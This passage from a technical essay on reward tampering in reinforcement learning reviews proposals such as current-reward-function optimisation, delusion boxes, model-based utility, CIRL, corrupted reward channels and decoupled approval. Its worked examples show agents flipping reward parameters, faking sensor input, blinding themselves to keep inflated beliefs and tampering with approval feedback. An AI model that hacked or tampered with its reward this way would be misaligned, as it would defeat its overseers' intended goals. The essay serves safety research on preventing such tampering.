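Everitt and colleagues try to remove the agent's motive to tamper because they doubt that isolation will hold, writing that "any (physical) aspect of the agent or its environment may be subject to change". They also list assumptions that may fail in practice, including well-defined channels for actions and observations and a division of time into discrete, objective steps. Several things their argument holds fixed may not stay fixed when a physical machine implements them.

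**Privacy.** A reward program uses power, gives off heat and occupies memory, so it affects the world before the agent does anything with its output. The effect is usually tiny, but it may be enough to make an ignoring agent change its reward function, because such an agent sees no disadvantage in the change and any gain is reason enough to make it.

The can robot has 100 units of charge. Collecting one can takes a step and uses 4 units, and running the reward program uses 1 more, so the robot can collect 20 cans. With a blank program that always returns zero and uses no power, the charge would last 25 steps. An ignoring robot predicts that it will go on collecting cans under its present function, so it expects 25 cans with the blank program and 20 with its present one. It installs the blank program, and then every plan scores zero and it has no reason to collect more cans. A considering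 robot foresees that it would stop collecting, so it keeps its function. It would accept a more efficient program that gives the same scores, which the designer would probably welcome.

The ignoring agent's pseudo-code offers a way to avoid this problem, because its predictive model covers only the ordinary state of the world and never refers to future reward functions. If the designer writes the model that way, the robot can't discover the saving. But a model learned from experience will use whatever predicts battery life, possibly including which program was running.

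**Whether the agent can influence $\Theta_k$.** An agent planning at step $k$ might have an incentive to make $\Theta_k$ give higher rewards. Everitt and colleagues dismiss this concern in a footnote because $\Theta_k$ comes before the action $A_k$ and the agent can't influence the past. Their diagram shows no step between $\Theta_k$ and $A_k$, but in a computer there is a search between them, which may read the reward parameters millions of times before it chooses an action.

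Suppose an earlier action set off an overwrite that reaches $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$ halfway through the planner's search. The planner has already scored the diamond plan at 15. It now scores the rock plan with the flipped parameter and gets 24 instead of −24. It picks the rocks, although this isn't the best plan under either reward function, since the rocks lose under the original and bringing in both rocks and diamonds would score higher under the flipped one. A designer can guard against this by copying the parameters before the search and comparing that copy with one made afterwards.

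The footnote's argument about motive is sound for the exhaustive search in the pseudo-code, which makes no choices along the way. Practical planners can't evaluate every policy, so they use partial results to decide which plans to evaluate next. They make those decisions after the search begins but before some readings of $\Theta_k$.

The agent must be able to evaluate the reward function on an imagined state without visiting it. The 2019 version calls this *query access* and considers it feasible in many applications, since the reward function is usually a computer program. It adds that the program's inputs must match how the agent represents the world.

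The can robot needs some engineering to do this. Its reward program runs on the office computer and expects radio signals from the bin. To evaluate a plan that would collect two cans, the robot has to send two made-up signals, and the computer has to return a reward value without adding them to the real count. Radio interference can change that value on its way back. Putting a copy of the program inside the robot removes the radio link but adds another piece of memory that must stay intact.

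Many agents that plan with a model learn to predict the reward *signal* from experience and never consult the reward function itself. This can restore the incentive to tamper, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it looks deceptively similar to current-reward-function optimization. An agent that wanders over the parameter tiles a few times will record unusually high rewards for rocks afterwards, and an accurate model of the signal will predict them. Planning with that model will lead the agent back to those tiles.

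**Memory of an initial function.** A designer may prefer the agent to keep optimizing the function it started with. The 2019 version points out that such an agent has to remember the initial function, so it actually optimizes its *current memory* of that function. The analysis is then much the same as before, with the memory in place of $\Theta_k$. It is worth keeping several copies, or one in storage that is hard to write to, because this makes an alteration less likely, but the agent still relies on whatever its memory currently contains.

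### Training a policy on returned numbers

So far the agent has been a planner that predicts outcomes and scores them before it acts. Most reinforcement learning systems instead act first, receive a reward, and then adjust the parameters of a policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more common.

The memory tile affects such a system differently. Suppose the training program stores each episode's total in a register before it updates the policy, and an agent that visits the tile has one chance in four of flipping a bit worth 64. The direct route returns 15. The detour returns 13 three times in four and 77 the fourth time, an average of 29. Training therefore favours the detour, even if the policy has no model of the register and no plan to corrupt it. The planner rejected the same detour, 13 to 15, because it used the correct value of what it predicted, whereas training uses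 the values the machine returned.

Part of the proof can apply to such a policy. If the designer computes every training reward from a protected copy of $\Theta_k$, a policy gains nothing by flipping the parameter tile, because the flipped parameter is never used to compute a returned number. The result applies only to a policy that is optimal for the returned numbers, and only if those numbers equal $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$. Training reinforces any action that reliably inflates a returned number through error.

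The training method can also determine whether the agent considers or ignores changes to its reward function, even if no one chose this deliberately. Everitt and colleagues suggest that SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally produce agents that consider such changes, while Q-learning, which learns from the best action available next, may naturally produce agents that ignore them. They regard incentives as a guide to behaviour in the limit of high capability, and accept that an actual agent's behaviour also depends on its training data and random seed.

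### Modification-Considering Value Learning

The 2021 paper names practical algorithms as an important next step. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built one for agents that learn from stored experiences. Their method treats each new experience (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) as a proposed modification of the agent.

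When an experience arrives, the program copies the agent twice. It trains one copy for a few thousand steps with the new experience included and the other for equally long without it. It then runs both resulting policies and scores them with the agent's present standards, which it freezes for the purpose:

$$\hat r_0 + \gamma\,\hat r_1 + \gamma^2\,\hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\,\hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n\,\hat q$$

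The reward model, a network trained to predict the reward for an action in a state, produces one $\hat r$ for each step of the run. A second network supplies $\hat q$, the agent's estimate of all the reward still to come after $n$ steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If including the experience lowers the score, the program discards the experience and resets the environment. Otherwise, the agent learns from it.

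One of the seven test environments is a version of rocks and diamonds. Diamonds earn 1 point per step and rocks −1, but a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to 10. The agent first trains in a version without the switch, so its reward model learns that rocks are bad. In the full version, it eventually presses the switch, pushes in a rock and receives 10. This unexpected reward triggers a check. The copy of the agent that learns from the experience starts pushing rocks, and the frozen reward model scores it below the copy that sticks to diamonds, so the agent does not learn from the experience. Over ten random seeds, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary learner exploited the switch. Results were similar in the other six environments, which include a simulated robot arm that earns a spurious 50 points by holding its tip in one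 small region.

The check did not reliably prevent hacking in a variant that compared the policy before and after a single update. By the time the policy visibly changed, the networks used to judge it had already learned to assign high value to the new behaviour. A learning system can use its current reward function to reject a change only if it consults that function early enough, which the long forecast makes possible.

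The accompanying guarantee depends on the accuracy of the scores. If the estimated return of each forecast policy is within $\epsilon$ of its true return, the method rejects any experience whose inclusion would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. When the scoring runs follow the environment's true dynamics, and there are enough of them to average out chance,

$$\epsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q$$

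where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the two networks. With the default settings, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, this is about $15.7\,\epsilon_R + 0.21\,\epsilon_Q$. If the reward model is never off by more than 0.05 and the value estimate never by more than 1, $\epsilon$ is about 1, and the guarantee covers only losses above 2 points. The best possible return is 20 when rewards lie between −1 and 1, so that is a tolerable margin. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real margin to be smaller still, because both copies face the same judge and many errors cancel. The guarantee covers one experience at a time, however, and puts no limit on the total loss from many admissions. To save time the program also skips the check when the observed reward is close to the predicted one, so a hack that raises the reward by less than the threshold gets through.

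The agent needs to begin with some experiences that contain no hacking. Without them, the method did no better than the ordinary learner. And if the reward model already rewards the wrong thing, the check will preserve that error. The paper's example is *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle collecting bonuses and never finished the course. A reward model that had learned to reward collecting those bonuses would score this behavior highly.

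In all these experiments, the switch changes a number that the environment sends, and no action can write to the reward model, the stored experiences or the code that compares the two scores. The results are encouraging evidence that a learner can use its current reward model to evaluate its own future, but they don't show what would happen if a tile altered any of those components. The $\epsilon$-accuracy assumption rules out any such tile that would make a large difference.

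Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler baseline. They froze the reward model after the initial training, dropped the check, and trained the policy on the frozen model's scores instead of the observed rewards. This is nearly an agent that optimizes a memory of its initial reward function. It matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments, including rocks and diamonds. It failed badly in a grid where a punishment depends on whether a supervisor is present. Nine of the ten seeds there finished below the worst seed trained on the true reward.

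In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, training with one seed produced a policy that exploited errors in the frozen model. The policy's predicted return climbed far above anything the robot could achieve, while its actual performance collapsed. Nobody had altered the reward model, and the hardware presumably worked. Training had found the errors by searching through many policies for high scores.

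## Rewards computed from beliefs or from inferred preferences

An agent can leave its reward function alone and still feed it false inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving and collects the reward for arriving. Scoring plans with the current reward function wouldn't prevent this, because that function rewards the car whenever its GPS shows it at the destination.

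The same problem arises in a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid where the reward function uses only the agent's camera view, which shows four tiles at a time, and counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. A special tile sticks a picture of a diamond onto part of the lens. The agent gets the most reward by visiting that tile until all four parts of its view show a diamond, and then going to the goal area.

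Two proposals respond by no longer basing the reward on raw observations. One computes it from the agent's beliefs about the world, and the other treats the right reward as an unknown fact about what people want.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the extreme case, an agent that can rewrite everything it senses. A *delusion box* sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. When the environment sends an observation $o^e$, the agent receives

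$$o = d(o^e)$$

The agent supplies the program $d$ itself, as part of each action. At the start, $d$ passes every observation through unchanged.

Consider an agent that maximizes a reward between 0 and 1 contained in its observations. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, because a working box can set the reward to 1. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get full reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

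$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5, it needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists, and it can become more certain by exploring.

Ring and Orseau argue, without claiming full proofs, that two other agents would also use the box. One has a goal defined by its observations, and it would write a short sequence that counts as success. The other gets a point for each correct prediction, and it would make the box output something easy to predict. They argue that an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box, because reading back its own program would teach it nothing about the world outside. In a footnote, they add that the Gödel machine's design, which leaves the reward inputs unprotected, would not stop an agent from using the box.

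In a further version, the environment can also read and overwrite the agent's code. A reward maximizer with a delusion box already gets as much reward as it can, so it only needs to keep its code intact, and under certain conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The environment stores the code and can change it, but cannot corrupt its execution, because an "external, infinitely fast computation device or oracle" runs it.

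### Scoring what the agent believes

Hibbard wrote *Model-based Utility Functions* as a reply to this result. His agent first learns a model of the environment from its actions and observations. It then computes utility from the variables in the model, weighted by how probable their values are given everything it has seen. Similarly, a person can care about dogs in another room through a belief about how they are doing.

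In one of his two examples, the environment contains a true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. If it watches the variable, it can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. With the delusion box switched on permanently, it can't see the variable and averages 0.5. It could program the box to display a value that matches its guess, but this would earn it nothing extra, because the utility function refers to the variable in the agent's model and not to the display.

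The agent leaves the box off because it needs accurate information to score well. This reason no longer applies in a fully predictable environment, where, as Hibbard notes, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation.

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must contain a description that can later be matched to part of the model, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy". The description may match nothing in the model, or the model may be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an inaccurate model causes much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

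Hibbard's proof about rewriting utility functions assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. He leaves the physical implementation outside the framework and concedes that an agent "may be unable to prevent other agents from corrupting its implementation".

### Who may change the predictive model

Everitt and colleagues restate the design for agents in general. A *predictive model*, $\Theta^{PM}$, forecasts what the agent will observe and summarizes the past in a belief state $B_t$, typically a list of numbers. The reward function takes the belief state as input instead of the observations.

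The same numbers can mean different things under different models. Suppose the world is in state 1 or state 2, and the agent is 90% confident that it is in state 1. One model might represent this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training replaces the first model with the second, a reward function written for the first will encourage the opposite behaviour, even though neither the world nor the agent's confidence has changed.

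This is the same time inconsistency as in the previous section, so the agent can treat it in the same two ways. Claim 8 of the paper is that a considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. It could also let the model change and adjust the reward function to match. Claim 9 is that an ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model. Both claims require a fixed reward function and extend the privacy assumption to the predictive model and its belief states.

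Claim 9 alone does not guarantee that the agent does the task. The reward function must also interpret the belief states correctly, or the agent may earn reward by entering states that the function misinterprets. The agent's history must also contain enough information to show whether the task is done. In the grid with the camera, the history is sufficient because the agent sees the real diamonds before any tampering and can clear its lens by adding a fifth picture. A model learning to predict future observations can therefore do better by keeping track of where the real diamonds are.

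### Swapping two stored numbers

In the two-state example, the model changes and the belief stays the same, but the stored belief can also change while the model stays the same. The can robot stores the probability that the office is tidy and the probability that it is messy, and its reward at each step is the first number. Suppose the office is messy, the robot's belief is (0.1, 0.9), and a memory fault swaps the two numbers. The reward rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and the robot stops collecting cans.

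The fault has altered neither the predictive model nor the reward function, and the robot had no motive to cause it. Claims 8 and 9 concern influence on $\Theta^{PM}$, so they don't apply. In the paper's equations, each belief state depends on the previous belief, the last action, the new observation and the predictive model, and none of these terms represents a damaged cell.

New observations can correct the belief. If the camera correctly distinguishes a tidy office from a messy one four times in five, each report of a mess divides the odds of "tidy" by four. The odds are 9 to 1 after the swap, and two reports bring them down to 9 to 16, a probability of 36%. But the robot has to keep looking, and it has less reason to look if it believes that the job is finished. A fault that writes (1, 0) is worse, because no observation can correct it. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of "messy"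 by how well a mess explains the new evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

Whether the robot would cause the swap on purpose depends on how it predicts its own future beliefs. Suppose a tile two steps away swaps the cells, and the robot has 20 steps left. If it tidies the office, which takes 10 steps, it expects ten rewards of 0.1 and then ten of 0.9, for a total of 10. It could instead visit the tile and then face the wall, so that no observation corrects the swapped belief.

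If the robot's model correctly updates beliefs on the observations it predicts, it gives the second plan a total reward of 2, because none of those observations would make "tidy" more likely. If the model instead forecasts what the memory cells will actually contain, it predicts two rewards of 0.1 and eighteen of 0.9, for a total of 16.4, and the robot goes to the tile. A planner that counted objects in the goal area had no reason to go to the memory tile in the previous section. A belief-based planner is more vulnerable to tampering because its reward function takes the contents of memory cells as input. The designer can require the correct updating rule for imagined futures, but the robot's hardware then has to apply that rule.

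### A reward that no action can change

The other proposal gives the agent an objective that is not stored in its memory. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and learns more about it by watching the human.

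In the office-supplies example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

If $\theta$ is 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, since one of each is worth only 1. A robot that initially considered every $\theta$ equally likely and expects people to act this way would conclude that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1. It would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each to signal a near-tie, and the robot understands the signal, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2. The robot's conclusion from seeing two paperclips therefore depends on its model of how people choose. Statisticians call this model a *likelihood function*, which gives the probability of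 each piece of data under each possible $\theta$.

Everitt and colleagues call this approach *direct learning* and observe that such an agent cannot tamper with its reward function "by definition". The game draws $\theta$ once, at the start, and no action affects it. On a causal influence diagram, no arrow leads from the agent's decisions to the intended reward function $\Theta_*$. The robot could erase its entire memory and a paperclip would still be worth 0.52 to the human. (Real preferences can change, and a robot might change them, but a fixed $\theta$ rules this out.)

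The robot never has access to $\theta$, however, so it has to act on its belief about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief. This makes optimal strategies much easier to compute, but it also means that anything that alters the belief can alter what the robot does. In the game, both players see the state and each other's actions without error, so the robot's data are always genuine.

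### Predicting evidence and interpreting it

Direct learning gives some protection against deliberate tampering with the data. Everitt and colleagues argue (Claim 4) that, under assumptions that parallel those for current-reward-function optimization, the agent's only instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward. A robot that forged a message from its supervisor would know it was forged and learn nothing from it. The claim does not exclude unpleasant ways of getting information, and Everitt and colleagues mention forceful interrogation of the user.

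This protection requires the agent to use the same model to predict its data and to interpret them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of an agent that doesn't. A chess-playing agent must choose between a neutral position, worth 0, and a lost one. It assigns probability 2/3 to the correct utility function, in which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a wrong one, in which losing is worth 1. It can also make its reward sensor report 1 whatever happens.

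The agent's predictive model correctly forecasts a reward of 1 if the agent loses and fixes the sensor. But the agent's rule for interpreting rewards doesn't account for a fixed sensor, so the agent treats a reward of 1 in a lost position as proof that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1 and deliberately loses. If the rule had accounted for the fixed sensor, the reward would have been uninformative, and the plan would have been worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, less than the neutral position.

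As a remedy, the paper allows only actions after which the predicted rewards are as likely as the agent's beliefs about utility imply. This rules out fixing the sensor at 1. In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states whose rewards were not falsified.

The restriction applies to actions the agent chooses. To conclude that the agent will go on to learn the true utility function, the paper also assumes that the reward signal stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. It considers accidental interference unlikely in most realistic scenarios. That may well be right for elaborate delusions such as a perfect fake chessboard, but a simple fault such as a broken wire is more likely to happen by accident.

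### Three presses of a stuck key

Suppose the office robot is inferring whether its supervisor prefers paperclips or staples, and initially assigns paperclips a 20% probability. The supervisor presses one of two keys each day. Under the designer's likelihood function, people press the key for their preferred item 95% of the time. The supervisor prefers staples and presses that key three days in a row, but a keyboard fault makes the computer record "paperclips" each time.

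Each recorded press is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely if the supervisor prefers paperclips. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds accordingly:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 19^3 \approx 1{,}715$$

The robot is now 99.94% sure that its supervisor wants paperclips. It has applied Bayes' rule correctly and has not tampered with anything. The likelihood function includes two explanations for a recorded press, a preference for paperclips or a slip of the finger, and three slips in a row are very unlikely.

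A designer can add a third explanation, that the keyboard is faulty and records "paperclips" whatever the supervisor presses, and give it a 1% probability. The probability of $n$ records of "paperclips" in a row is then $0.99 \times 0.95^n + 0.01$ if the supervisor prefers paperclips, and $0.99 \times 0.05^n + 0.01$ otherwise.

| "Paperclips" records in a row | Belief in paperclips, no fault term | Belief in paperclips, 1% fault term |
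|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.94% | 95% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 90% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 28% |

With the fault term, the robot eventually treats an unbroken run of presses for paperclips as evidence of a fault, because a supervisor who really wanted paperclips would hit the wrong key about five times in a hundred. Its belief then drifts back towards the original 20%.

This is an improvement, but only for the fault the designer described. If the keyboard's wires were crossed instead, the record would contain about 95 presses for paperclips and 5 for staples, just as it would if the wires were fine and the person had the opposite preference. The term for a stuck key would not help. A term that gave crossed wires a 1% chance would limit the damage, because no amount of data could then raise the odds that the person prefers paperclips by more than a factor of 99. The robot's confidence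 in that preference would level off at about 96%, though the same limit would apply when the wires were fine.

The designer must therefore know the kinds, rates and causes of faults, as with a Gödel machine's probabilistic axioms. The rate matters because, if the chance of a stuck key were one in a million, three records would again leave the robot about 99.94% sure.

An appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading* considers a general form of such a term, the probability of each received reward given the true reward and the state of the world. Everitt and Hutter fear it will be too hard to define in most contexts, because a designer usually can't tell from an agent's internal representation whether something has modified the agent's sensors. They add that a designer who could define the term might simply have the agent maximize the true reward.

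The robot can't learn the whole likelihood function from experience either. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to specify how data relate to it. One common choice is to assume that people are approximately rational, choosing better options more often than worse ones. Altered data may not fit that pattern. Engineers can at least test the keyboard separately by pressing known keys and checking the record, which requires no knowledge of anyone's preferences.

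A fault term also covers only what happens to the data before the robot uses them. If a fault changes the stored value of the final 28%, the likelihood has no term for it. Storing the original key presses and periodically recalculating the belief from them would catch many such errors, if the stored presses are intact.

### What would have happened under a safe policy

With *counterfactual reward functions*, the designer doesn't need to specify how people's choices reveal their preferences. The designer picks a simple, fixed policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ that has little influence on the user. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed that policy from the start, and uses that function to score its actual behavior. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent has seen how the user updates reward functions,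 so it can work out that the user would have told it to collect diamonds, and it collects them.

The agent gains nothing by overwriting the real reward parameters, since they don't determine what the reward function would have been in the counterfactual history. Everitt and colleagues state in their Claim 5 that the agent's only instrumental goal for the real reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

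The agent may also disregard a genuine correction. Suppose the user sees it blocking a doorway and changes its reward function to penalize this. Under the safe policy, the agent would never have gone near the doorway and the user would not have made the change, so the agent may keep blocking it. For both direct learning and counterfactual rewards, Everitt and colleagues suggest a fallback in which the agent ignores future changes to its *learning process* when it plans, so that it has no reason to stop the user from replacing a process that goes wrong.

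The agent can learn how reward updates work by observing them, but only if the same stable mechanisms would operate in both the actual history and the history under the safe policy. If the supervisor's keyboard was faulty before the robot arrived, it would also have been faulty under the safe policy, and the counterfactual reward function contains the error. If the robot broke the keyboard by backing into the table, the keyboard would have worked in the safe history. To predict this, the robot needs a model in which the collision caused the fault. Otherwise, it will assume the keyboard was also broken in the safe history and optimize for paperclips.

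## Decoupled feedback: scoring actions that were not taken

In the stuck-key example, every message about the supervisor's preference passed through one faulty keyboard, so the robot had nothing to check the record against. A second keyboard in another room could have exposed the fault. Proposals for *decoupled feedback* use this idea by letting the agent learn about a state or action while it is in a different state or taking a different action. Tampering may still corrupt the feedback that arrives while it happens, but that feedback need not be about the tampering.

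### Why arbitrary corruption defeats every agent

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extend the MDP with a *corruption function* $C$. If the true reward in state $s$ is $\dot R(s)$, the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

The subscript means that corruption can differ from state to state. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower, $C$ turns every true reward into 1, and elsewhere it might leave rewards unchanged. The same function can represent a software bug, a wet sensor or deliberate tampering.

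*Regret* measures how much true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the facts. If the true rewards and the corruption could be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption function undoes the change before the agent sees it. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 for showering and 0.2 for baking. In the first world, both numbers are correct. In the mirror world, showering is worth 0 and baking 0.8. A robot that always showers loses nothing in the first world and 0.8 per step in the mirror world, while a robot that always bakes has the opposite result. A robot that splits its time equally loses 0.4 per step in both worlds, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

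In general, suppose a policy earns $G$ in the first world over $t$ steps, where the best policy would earn $M$ and the worst $m$. The agent sees the same observations in both worlds and so behaves the same way, which means it earns $t - G$ in the mirror world, where the best possible total is $t - m$. Its two regrets add up to

$$(M - G) + \big((t-m) - (t-G)\big) = M - m$$

So at least one of them must be at least $(M-m)/2$. Greater intelligence cannot help, because no observation distinguishes the two worlds.

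A designer therefore has to assume something about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues prove that assuming it affects at most $q$ states, though natural, isn't enough for an agent that learns only from ordinary rewards. With 100 risky states, of which at most two are corrupt, there are environments where such an agent loses 0.99 per step in the long run, close to the maximum of 1. This holds even if the agent treats the reward as evidence about the true reward and isn't trying to inflate it, because it settles on whichever state looks best and cannot find out that the state is corrupt.

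### Asking about one state from another

An ordinary learner observes a state's reward only while in that state. Suppose a robot is in a house with two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room corrupts the signals the robot receives there. The robot observes 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0 (if the second room is corrupt), or both 1 (if the first is).

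Now suppose the robot can learn the rewards of both rooms from either one, and each time it gets 0 for the first room and 1 for the second. Any other true rewards would require both rooms to be corrupt, so these values must be right.

If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the robot can learn the true reward of every state, provided it can observe each one either from a state guaranteed to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. For example, the shower robot might ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth. If two states are corrupt, five reports are enough, because at least three are correct and outvote the others. Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations in a laboratory could realistically meet this condition. They think stories could too, because stories describe many kinds of situation and the agent can receive them almost anywhere. They are less optimistic about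 cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a supervisor's action mostly gives information about states within easy reach. They construct a case in which the robot misperceives the supervisor in one state, no other state provides evidence to correct the mistake, and the robot stays in the wrong state permanently.

The theorem allows some states to corrupt the signal, but it requires that the robot can get from any state to any other. A sensor that short-circuits in the shower and recovers when it dries fits these conditions. If the sensor stays broken, the robot may also receive corrupted feedback in the kitchen. The robot's state then has to include the sensor's condition. Once the sensor breaks, the robot can't return to a state with a working sensor, and every state it can still reach may be corrupt. The proof also assumes that the robot remembers the reports and counts the votes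 correctly.

When decoupled feedback isn't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilisation*, which means choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of taking the highest. This makes the agent less likely to choose a state whose observed reward is high only because of an error. The agent's average loss is at most about 0.06 per step if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can stay in any state it chooses.

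### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) applies decoupling to actions. The agent learns from *approval*, a supervisor's score for how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. Because the score already accounts for those consequences, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval now. Researchers call this *myopic* optimization.

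Scoring each action after the agent takes it would give the agent a motive to tamper, because the action could corrupt its own score. The agent could instead describe each action and wait for a score before acting, but a supervisor would then have to be present at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. In state $s$, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy $\pi_\theta$. It takes the first, $a$, and asks the supervisor to score the second, $k$, called the *query*.

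If $\delta(s,k)$ is the supervisor's true approval of the query and $s'$ is the state that follows the action, the agent receives

$$\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$$

where $c$ is the corruption function. It then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of its policy:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the query more likely, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A high score makes the agent more likely to choose $k$ in future, while $a$ is not scored. If $k$ and $a$ were always the same action, this would be the ordinary policy-gradient algorithm applied to approval.

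The guarantee requires *additive, query-independent corruption*, meaning that the state after the action may shift the feedback by any amount, but by the same amount for every query:

$$c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}$$

For example, a robot might press a button that adds ten points to whatever score is on its way.

### Where the corruption term disappears

Under this assumption, Proposition 7 of the paper states that the expected update is the same as it would be with no corruption. Substituting the corrupted feedback into the update and separating the terms gives

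$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the update the designer wants. In the second, $c_{s'}$ depends on the action and on chance events in the environment, while the gradient depends on the query. Because the agent draws the two independently, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

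$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}] \times \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

Statisticians call the gradient of a log-probability the *score function* (this has nothing to do with the agent's score), and its mean is zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

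The probabilities always add up to 1, so making some queries more likely makes others less likely, and a bonus that is the same for every query has no net effect. The corruption term is therefore zero, however large $\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]$ is. In ordinary approval learning, the queried action is the action taken, so $c_{s'}$ and the gradient depend on the same sampled action, and the expectation doesn't factor into a product.

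For this to work, the supervisor only has to score tampering lower than useful work, even if it doesn't recognize the tampering and marks it down for another reason, such as looking like a waste of time.

### Four kinds of corruption

Suppose an agent can either act honestly, which has a true approval of +1, or tamper, which has a true approval of −1, and it tampers with probability $p$. We can compare what happens when tampering corrupts the feedback in different ways.

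| Effect of tampering on the feedback | Ordinary learning: honest, tampering | Decoupled: average for honest queries | Decoupled: average for tampering queries | Honest action's lead when decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to any score | 1, 9 | $1 + 10p$ | $-1 + 10p$ | $2$ |
| Adds 10 only if the query is about tampering | 1, 9 | $1$ | $-1 + 10p$ | $2 - 10p$ |
| Reverses the sign | 1, 1 | $1 - 2p$ | $-1 + 2p$ | $2(1-2p)$ |
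| Replaces the score with a constant $v$ | 1, $v$ | $(1-p) + vp$ | $-(1-p) + vp$ | $2(1-p)$ |

With the general bonus, the observed reward is 9 for tampering and 1 for honesty, so ordinary learning reinforces tampering. Decoupled learning applies the bonus equally often to queries about the honest action and queries about tampering, so the honest action stays 2 points ahead at every $p$.

The other effects violate the assumption. If the bonus reaches only queries about tampering, the agent gains when it happens to tamper and ask about tampering in the same step. Below $p = 0.2$ this happens too rarely to matter and training makes tampering rarer, but above 0.2 training makes it more common. Reversing the sign of the scores has the same kind of tipping point at 0.5. Replacing the scores with a constant never makes tampering more rewarding than honesty under decoupling, but honesty's advantage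 shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1, because almost none of the supervisor's real scores reach the agent.

A score register can produce several of these patterns, depending on how it fails. If the register is a counter and the robot can trigger extra pulses, those pulses add the same amount to every score. If the register sticks, it returns a constant. If it stores the score in the usual floating-point format and a fault flips the sign bit, +1 becomes −1 and −1 becomes +1, as in the table. The same flip is worse if the score is a one-byte signed integer, because +1 becomes −127 and −1 becomes 127. The honest action's lead is then $2 - 256p$, so training reinforces tampering once $p$ exceeds 1/128.

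Memory layout can also determine whether a bonus applies to all scores or only one. A fault in a register that all scores pass through may affect every query. But if the supervisor fills in a table with one memory cell per action, a fault in the cell for tampering raises only the score for tampering.

### An expected update and an actual one

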